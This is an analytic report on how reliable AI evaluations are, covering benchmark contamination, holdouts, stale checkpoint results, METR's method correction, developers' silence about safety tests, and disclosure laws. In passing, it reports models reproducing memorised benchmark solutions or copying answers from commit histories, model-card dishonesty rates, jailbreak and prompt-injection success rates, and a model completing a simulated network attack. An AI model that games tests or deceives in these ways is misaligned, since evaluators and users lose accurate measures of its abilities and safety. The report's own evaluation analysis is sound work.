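OpenAI then tested whether models from three companies had already seen the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the problems and their official solutions, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce an official solution or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Gemini could recite a fix when given only the problem's ID number. Because GPT-5 might have given away answers in its questions, OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but not the number of problems affected, so the results don't show how much of the benchmark each model had seen.

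Faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it. A reader who sees 80% can't tell which error is larger, and so can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same.

The public request probably mattered as much as the audit. Even developers that privately distrusted the benchmark had a reason to report a score, because customers and rivals expected one and might have taken its absence for a bad result. After the benchmark's creator publicly disowned it, developers could omit the score and expect readers to know why.

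### SWE-bench Pro, recommended in February and retracted by July

OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The data company Scale AI had launched it the previous September as a harder test meant to resist contamination. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) says the test uses code that models had not yet seen. When OpenAI checked the test for leaks, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

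The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents confirmed 200 of these, with a researcher making the final judgement. A separate group of engineers, five per task, confirmed 249. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it. The true share could be higher, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

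These figures also cast doubt on the top score. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 are sound on the engineers' count. The model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 on the agents' count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but neither count lists enough tasks with this main fault to explain all of these passes. In the other cases, the model must have met requirements that were missing from the description or contradicted it. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code or seen the answer.

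The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Those models could look up the answers during the test even if they hadn't seen them in training.

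OpenAI's advice had moved developers from one faulty benchmark to another in under half a year. When developers all use the same test, its mistakes affect all their results. But OpenAI could find the mistakes in both audits because engineers could read the tasks, the tests and the official solutions.

### Publishing the questions or holding them back

A holdout is test material that its designers keep unpublished so that developers can't train on it. Holdouts slow leaks, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. If nobody outside the testing organization had been able to read SWE-bench Verified, models would have had less chance to memorize it, but its 82 faulty problems might have kept lowering scores unnoticed.

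When only some of a test's questions are public, evaluators can check how much those questions affect a model's score. About 15% of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are public, and METR (2026) recalculated its results without them. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop suggests a leak, but it may have another cause. It came almost entirely from a few public research tasks in which a model has to optimize something, and Opus 4.6 does unusually well on similar tasks elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the result mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate. Comparing public and private questions can therefore raise a suspicion of contamination, but confirming it takes more evidence.

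MLCommons, the industry consortium with the jailbreak benchmark, has written down where it draws the line. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a policy under which the consortium publishes:

- its general methods, its scoring rules and the measured error rates of its automatic graders;
- each system's overall grade, and how much less safely it behaves under attack;
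- results for each type of hazard and each type of attack, averaged over all the systems.

MLCommons withholds the attack prompts, the code, the identity of the attacks, and the models and settings that make up its grader. A developer with the prompts could train its model to refuse them without making it safer in general, and a criminal could use them. Because MLCommons treats every publication as irreversible, it judges each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the typical harm.

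MLCommons also withholds each system's score on each hazard, but for a different reason. The grader still makes too many errors, and there are only 24 original prompts per hazard, so MLCommons can't yet give those scores a reliable margin of error. It plans to publish them when it can. Until then, organizations that respond to child sexual exploitation won't have individual systems' scores on that hazard, which child-safety experts have told MLCommons would be useful to them.

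MLCommons keeps the full evidence and offers it to authorized auditors and trusted researchers to make up for what the public can't see. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the test. Maple and colleagues report that, so far, a member organization has reviewed how the attacks were implemented. That is better than no review, but a regulator would have more reason to rely on an auditor from outside the consortium.

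Holdouts could also have side effects on the market. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, funders and the press. Each developer had a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark's score was a weighted average of these abilities plus noise, and customers' satisfaction was another average, weighted by what they needed. Developers spent money each month to improve, guided partly by the benchmarks. The researchers then compared each benchmark's published scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what it tested.

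When private benchmarks replaced public ones, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs in which language models played the developers.

The result arises because the simulated holdouts weight each ability differently from the public questions. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning would get 0.57 on a public medical benchmark that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, but 0.61 on private questions that are 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning. The model is no better at medicine and the developer's customers are no happier, so the private score overstates the model's quality even more than the public score, which was already too high.

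When Dave and colleagues kept the questions private but left the scoring weights unchanged, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the runs with simple rule-following developers, at least 93% of the effect came from the change in scoring and almost none from developers investing differently. The simulation therefore shows what follows if private questions reward a somewhat different mix of skills, not that secrecy makes developers behave better or worse. Changing the starting set of benchmarks also changed the outcome, and clinical and legal reasoning no longer widened in the rule-based runs.

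Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses and haven't tested them on real benchmarks. Still, they suggest that any organization with a holdout could check whether its private questions measure the same skills in the same proportions as the public ones.

Testers could keep questions private while a test is in use, let a few outside auditors read them, and publish them when they retire the test. Readers would learn about faults only after the test was retired, when leaked answers do no harm. Somebody would have to keep writing new questions, which is expensive. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. It also asks benchmark designers to protect published files with passwords, and asks developers to filter marked test material out of their training data.

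### Claude Mythos Preview: two checkpoints under one name

A test result can go out of date if the model changes, even if the test stays secret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected partners access to find weaknesses in their own software. UK AISI had tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

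AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack on a simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

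In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. This checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10. AISI warned that its estimates can change with later versions of a model, even without a new release.

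Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that there were two versions of the model: an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. Some testers had measured the early one. The better-known April result was therefore out of date for the deployed model from the day AISI published it, though readers may have assumed it described the version the partners were using.

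This caused a public argument. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and some people concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI points out that they were right about the early checkpoint. Both sides had read accurate results, but they were using the same name for two different models. METR avoids this confusion by labelling its entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)".

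### Whether three successes and six successes are really different

It's tempting to conclude from these numbers that the newer checkpoint was twice as good, but ten attempts each are too few to establish any improvement. Fisher's exact test shows why. There were nine successes in 20 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would decide how those nine divide between them. The probability that exactly three go to the older one is

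C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the more lopsided splits, with two, one or none for the older checkpoint, gives 0.185. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this to 0.37. So two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more successes 37% of the time.

A likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. The results are only about 2.5 times as probable under the best-fitting success rates, 30% and 60%, as under a single shared rate of 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint, which is expensive at up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

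The p-value of 0.37 doesn't mean that the checkpoints were equally good. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at "Cooling Tower" and failed them all, combining the two simulations lowers the p-value to about 0.07. Epoch AI's comparison over many cyber tests also found the newer April checkpoint well ahead of the older one. The newer checkpoint was probably stronger, but most of the evidence for that comes from outside the 32-step test.

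Even a clear difference might not have come from the model alone. The success rate depends on the whole configuration, and several parts of it could have changed between the two tests:

- the agent software, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting;
- the hacking tools available to it;
- the way the software shortens the record of earlier work when it no longer fits in the model's context;
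- the instructions, and any repairs to the simulated network.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard agent and tools from the original version of the test. AISI gives the same limit of 100 million tokens in both of its accounts but doesn't state whether everything else stayed the same. The best way to compare two checkpoints would be to rerun both in the same week with the same software.

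AISI keeps conditions more constant in its separate collection of shorter cyber tasks, giving every model a simple agent and only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results from different years. It acknowledges that this understates what newer models can do. As with GPT-6 Astra's two scores, the fixed conditions are better for comparing models, while the larger budget is better for judging how dangerous a model is.

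### METR's correction of March 2026

The published number can change even when the test, the model and the recorded runs all stay the same. METR should have chosen the horizon and the steepness, β, of each model's success curve to fit the data as well as possible. Until 3 March 2026 its program instead maximized

10 × (fit to the data) − β²

The second term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians add such penalties on purpose to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it was a mistake that made every curve a little too flat.

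For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer horizon. METR has few tasks long enough to defeat such a model, so the data mostly show that it does well on shorter ones, and the curve has to be extended from there to the point where success falls to 50%. The earlier illustrative model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours has a β of about 0.86. Lower β to 0.76, keep the 80% horizon at two hours, and the 50% horizon becomes

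2 × 4^(1/0.76) ≈ 12.4 hours

Correcting a mistake of this size would cut the published horizon by 19%. METR's actual correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. A regulator with a threshold of 11 hours would have restricted the illustrative model before the correction but not after it, even though the model had done the same work.

The correction was small next to the uncertainty METR already reported. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the result depends so much on which tasks METR includes. The result also depends on which curve METR fits to the data. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was better, because a flawless record on easy tasks makes the fitted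 curve drop more steeply. Other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

But this mistake lengthened the horizons of all the strongest models, so it didn't cancel out the way random errors tend to over many models. Anyone who had used those horizons to estimate how fast AI was improving would have slightly overestimated it.

A few weeks earlier, in January, METR (2026) had also enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this brought the top of the confidence interval down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. That is an improvement, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Because the tasks changed, a horizon from 2025 and one from 2026 may not be comparable, even for the same model.

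METR handles these revisions well. It labels each version of its method, keeps the older results available, and lists every update with its date, including the March correction.

A correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original result, though. News reports, slides and policy papers keep repeating the first number. A rival developer that has read the correction can't assume that the regulator has, so the old figure may remain common knowledge even though those who checked know the new one. Testers could help by announcing corrections through the same channels as the original result and printing the method's version next to every number, so that readers can see when a number is out of date.

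### How staleness changes the regulator's decision

In the running example, a single pass raises the probability that a model has the safety property from 0.5 to 0.83, and the regulator permits release at 0.8. Now let there be a 30% chance that the result no longer says anything about the deployed model, perhaps because the developer has replaced the checkpoint. In that case the regulator is back at its prior of 0.5. Its overall probability is

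0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73

and it should refuse. It can tolerate at most an 8% chance that the result is stale.

This makes it possible to calculate an expiry date. If a result has the same chance of going stale every month, the pass loses its value as follows:

| Chance of going stale each month | Months until the probability drops below 0.8 | Months until it drops to 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 | 35 |
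| 2% | 4.1 | 18 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 7 |

The pass in this example expires quickly because it only just met the threshold. A model that had passed two independent tests would start at 0.96, and the regulator could accept a 34% chance that both results had gone out of date together.

Returning to the prior may also be too generous. Later checkpoints tend to be more capable, so if a model passed a dangerous-capability test by not showing the capability, its successor is more likely to have it. If the regulator would give a changed model only a 0.3 chance of having the safety property, the regulator's overall probability that the model has the property falls to 0.67.

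If the current model passed a new test, the 0.73 would rise to 0.93, provided that the new test's errors are independent of the old one's. But a second pass on a leaked conduct test might add no evidence, because the model could have learned the answers to both. The remedy depends on why the result is out of date. If the model has changed, testers need to run the test again, and if the test has leaked, they need new questions. If the method has been revised, they only need to recalculate the result from the old records, assuming they kept them.

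### Expiry dates and triggers for retesting

Developers' policies rarely put an expiry date on a test result. They mostly rely on regular reports or on triggers, which are events that oblige the developer to test again.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. (Effective compute combines training compute with gains from better algorithms.) Version 3.0 is instead built around risk reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. It also promised to explain how a new model affects the analysis if that model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report.

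A trigger based on compute could easily miss a change like the one in Mythos Preview. Two checkpoints of one model probably differ by much less than a factor of four in compute, and the stronger one arrived well under six months after the weaker one. A trigger based on capability would catch the change, but only if somebody tests the new checkpoint. Developers could solve this by running a short, cheap test on every checkpoint they deploy, and running the full set if the score changes.

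Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must reassess a model if it changes the deployment conditions so much that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies, for instance by letting customers fine-tune the model or by releasing its weights. The company decides for itself when a change is that large.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines triggers with a deadline. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the models that pose the greatest risks, signatories send a report to the EU's AI Office with their reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The code's examples of such grounds cover most of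 the problems described here:

- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power in use.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- Something has undermined the external validity of the evaluations, meaning how well they predict behaviour outside the test.
- Methods of evaluation have materially improved.

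If the developer plans the change itself, it has to finish updating the report before it makes the changed model available. This would prevent the deployed version from being stronger than the one in the report.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In the running example, a six-month interval is short enough only if the monthly chance of staleness is below about 1.4%. A rate that low seems optimistic for AI models in 2026, when OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in less than six months. Signatories can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, or if they will release a more capable one within a month. But an unchanged model's result can still go stale if the test turns out to be faulty, and the AI Office would then get an update only if the developer noticed the fault and accepted that it undermined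 the report.

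## Missing safety reports: what silence tells a reader

Developers sometimes release a model without publishing any safety results. Economists showed in the early 1980s that readers can learn almost as much from this kind of silence as from a report, but only under conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose models come in four equally common quality levels, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each developer knows its model's level and can either publish proof of it or stay silent, and wants readers to think as highly of the model as possible.

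1. If every developer stays silent, readers expect the average level, 2.5. A developer at level 4 does better by publishing.
2. Once level 4 publishes, a silent developer must be at level 1, 2 or 3, so readers expect 2. A developer at level 3 now does better by publishing.
3. That leaves levels 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so level 2 publishes as well.
4. Only level 1 gains nothing by publishing, so readers assume that a silent developer is at level 1.

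Vague statements don't help a developer hide a weak result. If a developer proves only that its model is "at least level 2", readers assume it is level 2, because a developer with a level 3 model would have said so. "We have evaluated this model for safety" would be true of a model at any level, so readers should treat it like silence.

This works only if readers can verify what developers publish. If a developer at level 1 could claim level 4 without anyone finding out, readers could not rely on the claim and would have no reason to rate a silent developer lower. Publishing must also do the developer little harm. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 0.6 of a level. At the third step, a developer at level 2 would gain only 0.5 by publishing, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops there. An AI developer may face this kind of harm, because a detailed safety result can help attackers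 or show rivals how strong the model is.

Readers also need to know that the developer has a result it could publish, and to be sceptical enough to assume the worst if the developer doesn't publish it.

### Developers with nothing to publish, and readers who trust them

In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analysed what happens when a firm may have no information to disclose. Suppose only half the developers have tested their models, and the rest can't prove that they haven't. If the tested developers at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, readers can't distinguish them from the untested developers, whose average level is 2.5. The silent group then averages about 2.17, so a developer at level 2 prefers to stay silent, while one at level 3 still publishes.

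Developers at level 2 start to publish only when more than two-thirds of developers have tested. Those at level 1 can hide their results as long as some developers haven't tested. A developer with a bad result therefore benefits if readers believe it never ran the test.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are sceptical enough of silence. In its game, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The first player earned more when the second guessed a higher number, and the second earned more for guessing accurately. Everyone knew that the first player had seen the number, so Dye's exception didn't apply and only the lowest number should have stayed hidden.

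The first players mostly showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many of the second players guessed too high when they weren't shown a number, unless they had received repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, the first players predicted these guesses accurately, so they could tell when hiding a number would benefit them.

Readers of AI safety reports rarely get feedback on their guesses about missing results, because unpublished results usually stay unpublished. A regulator with expert staff may interpret a missing result better than the players in a laboratory game do, but an ordinary customer probably won't.

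### Silence in the running example

Suppose a developer runs the illustrative test once, with probability t, and publishes the result only if the model passes. With the same pass rates as before, the chance of silence is 1 − 0.95t for a model with the safety property and 1 − 0.20t for a model without it. Starting from a probability of 0.5,

P(property | silence) = (1 − 0.95t) / [(1 − 0.95t) + (1 − 0.20t)]

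| Share of developers that test | Probability of the property after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.06 |

A published pass still gives 0.83, because the developer had only one attempt.

The regulator in this example needs 0.8 to permit a release, so it would refuse a silent developer in every row, as it would if the test did not exist. Silence matters more to readers who will use a model unless they have a reason not to. A customer who avoids models below 0.4 would use a silent developer's model if 20% of developers test, but not if 80% do.

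Delay makes silence harder to interpret. If every developer tests, but half of those that pass haven't published the result by launch day, silence then leaves the probability at 0.37, the same as if only half had tested. If a developer is still silent long after any pass would have been published, the probability falls to 0.06.

The table also assumes that developers of safe and unsafe models are equally likely to test. That may be wrong, since careful developers probably do more both to make their models safe and to test them. If 80% of developers whose models have the property test, and only 20% of the others do, the probability that a model has the property when its developer publishes nothing is 0.20 instead of 0.37, even though half of all developers test in either case.

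### Grok 4, July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that xAI and other developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. xAI didn't answer when she asked whether a card existed.

People also disagreed in public about whether xAI had tested the model at all. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that other developers at least did something to assess safety before deployment and that "xAI does not", as Futurism reports. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that this was false and that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

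Hendrycks was defending the company, but in the running example his reply makes the missing card stronger evidence against the model. A reader who believed Marks would set t to zero and learn nothing about the model from the missing card. If the reader believed Hendrycks instead, t would be one, and the probability of the safety property would fall to 0.06 if xAI published only passes. However, a company that doesn't test might deserve a lower prior.

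xAI ended the silence after about six weeks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, calls the model's biology skills the area of highest concern. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 answered 60% of the text questions in a test of practical virology correctly through the programming interface and 71% in the web version. Human experts scored 22%. On a test of finding mistakes in biological protocols, it scored 47% and 44%, against 38% for experts.

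xAI said it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons. With safeguards on, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's own refusal tests, including those with jailbreaks. It did worse as an agent, carrying out 14% of the malicious tasks in a public benchmark called AgentHarm. The company judged the overall risk to be low.

A high score on a dangerous-capability test counts as a failure, so xAI's missing card contained bad news, as the unravelling argument implies. But xAI then published it, which a developer that publishes only passes would not do. Slow paperwork explains the six-week delay about as well as concealment does.

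The card doesn't settle the argument between Marks and Hendrycks either. It covers the versions "now available to our customers" and gives no dates for the tests, so xAI may have run some or all of them after the release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) does state that the company tested that model before releasing it.

Google had similarly released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card that spring. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no model card. Once Google had confirmed the tests, readers could no longer suppose that it had nothing to publish. The report could still have been merely late, as OpenAI's model card for Deep Research had been by several weeks.

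### What xAI has published since

xAI's later cards include results that a company trying to look good would have left out. According to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, its card for Grok Code Fast 1 gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, when xAI's own framework had set the limit at 50%. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because people would use the model mainly for programming. The post's author wasn't persuaded, but could make the criticism only because xAI had published the number.

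xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is more detailed than the Grok 4 card. It adds an automated audit of the model's behaviour and reports that in tests with pressure to lie, the dishonesty rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27%. It also reports that system prompts encouraging misuse worked on 32% of occasions, up from 16%.

Two other results look bad only when compared with those in the old card. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, compared with 14% for Grok 4. In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20 and 2% of the time against Grok 4. The new card includes Grok 4's figures for deception and biology, but not for these two tests. The comparison may be unfair to Grok 4.20, because xAI tested Grok 4 with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests and warned it about attacks, and may not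 have used the same setup for Grok 4.20.

A published report can also leave out specific information. xAI says that outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20 for refusals and for deceptive and scheming behaviour, but the model card omits their names and findings. Readers should be most suspicious of missing results when they know the results exist, as they do here. But the evaluators might have asked xAI not to publish them, or found nothing that the company's own tests had missed.

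xAI's *Trust & Safety* page now says that the company publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models, and there are cards for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. If xAI keeps this up, a missing card will be much more informative than it was in July 2025. Regular publication isn't the same as safety, though. The Future of Life Institute still gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026, along with DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

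### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the main figures, which cover 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

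| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases presumably came with some safety information that didn't meet SemiAnalysis's definition. To count, a disclosure had to give a specific result for a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety didn't count.

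The low percentage depends partly on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, explains that the 857 releases consist of 741 product models and 116 research models, and that the researchers didn't count a flagship model's results for its other sizes and versions. A developer that released one model in ten sizes and tested only the largest would therefore score 10%, even if the smaller ones posed little danger. SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank developers by safety, because developers name and divide their versions differently.

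SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish reports for some of their major releases, but counting all their minor versions since 2021 the same way might also give a low percentage. The 3.6% figure is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. A better comparison is SemiAnalysis's finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. That finding doesn't depend on how many small variants a company releases.

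The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in risk assessment disclosure at American companies (xAI and Meta) as well as Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba).

Silence is very weak evidence when almost all developers are silent. If every developer behaved as in the running example, and 3.6% of releases came with a published pass, silence about one of the 813 models would lower the probability that it has the safety property only from 0.50 to 0.49.

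Some of these developers may have few results to publish. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. Several people also told Asia Society's researchers that American restrictions on computing power leave the laboratories with less of it for testing. That explanation is plausible, though it suits people who want the restrictions lifted.

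DeepSeek says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, so Dye's excuse doesn't apply. Readers still can't infer the worst from its silence. If a developer would withhold even a pass because neither its customers nor its government asks to see one, it stays silent whatever the result, and the probability stays at 0.5. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Some developers may also give results to the authorities but not the public.

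Shared testing doesn't necessarily make up for missing safety reports. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has run since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance. A result from such a programme would count in SemiAnalysis's tally only if it named the model.

### What a legal duty to publish changes

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they find in testing, as CNA explained in September 2026. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety, but this discourages false statements more than it discourages silence.

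California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further. Both focus on developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its law to bring it close to California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Much the same |
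| When the model report is due | By the time the developer deploys the model | Much the same |
| Permitted redactions | Mainly trade secrets and material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar |
| Who oversees it | The attorney general, who can sue | The attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

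These rules help meet the conditions for unravelling. A deadline makes it harder for a developer to claim that a report it is withholding is only delayed. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers somewhat more reason to believe what developers publish. However, nobody has to check a report before it is published.

But SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments it carries out under its own framework, and doesn't list tests that it must run. A developer that promises many tests must account for all of them, while one with a vague framework can comply with a thin report. Readers of a thin report therefore still face Dye's problem, because they can't tell whether the developer had nothing more to publish. They can at least read the framework and see how little it promised. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*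 (2025), which the company updated two days before SB 53 took effect, states that it complies with the law, but that is the company's own assessment.

Redactions also leave gaps, but readers know about them because a developer in California must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Suppose developers have a good reason to redact 30% of all results on the illustrative test, and also redact every failure on some pretext. A reader who saw a redacted result would then put the probability that the model has the safety property at 0.28. California developers must also keep the full version for five years. If the attorney general regularly asked for these versions, developers would have less reason to invent pretexts, and a redaction would be less damaging to those that had good reasons.

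The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that only just qualifies has about $1.4 million in revenue a day, so California's largest fine for a single violation is less than one day's revenue, and New York's largest fine for a repeat violation is a little over two days'. The developer may worry more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

California's law has already led to at least one public accusation. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI might have broken the law with its Astra releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said that OpenAI hadn't published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. This is an allegation, not a court's finding. CNA's explainer from the same week describes the fines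 the law allows but doesn't mention any the state has imposed. New York's law doesn't take effect until 2027, so it has no enforcement record to compare.

Even without a fine, the accusation shows how a duty changes what readers can infer. When xAI published nothing about Grok 4, critics could call this reckless but had to guess whether there was anything to publish. By contrast, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's publications with what OpenAI had said it would publish. Other states' measures, such as Illinois's SB 315, will help readers in this way only to the extent that they specify what must be published, by when, and who will act if it isn't.

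Employees could also reveal that a company is withholding a result. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a bad test result might not be covered, and would have to consider that before telling anyone.

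How California handles these gaps may matter beyond the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One of those choices is how to use information the public never sees, such as the regular summaries large developers must send the state about catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

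## Government tests that are not published: what each regulator can know

A government may have tested a model even when the developer has published nothing about it. In the United States, officials can examine the most capable models before release under rules that the White House has kept secret, and nobody has to disclose the results.

### The American framework

The rules come from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level.

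Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order doesn't authorize a mandatory licence, so officials can't use the framework to forbid a release.

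The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed it the next day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that these companies couldn't scan or photograph the final copy, so they rely largely on memory.

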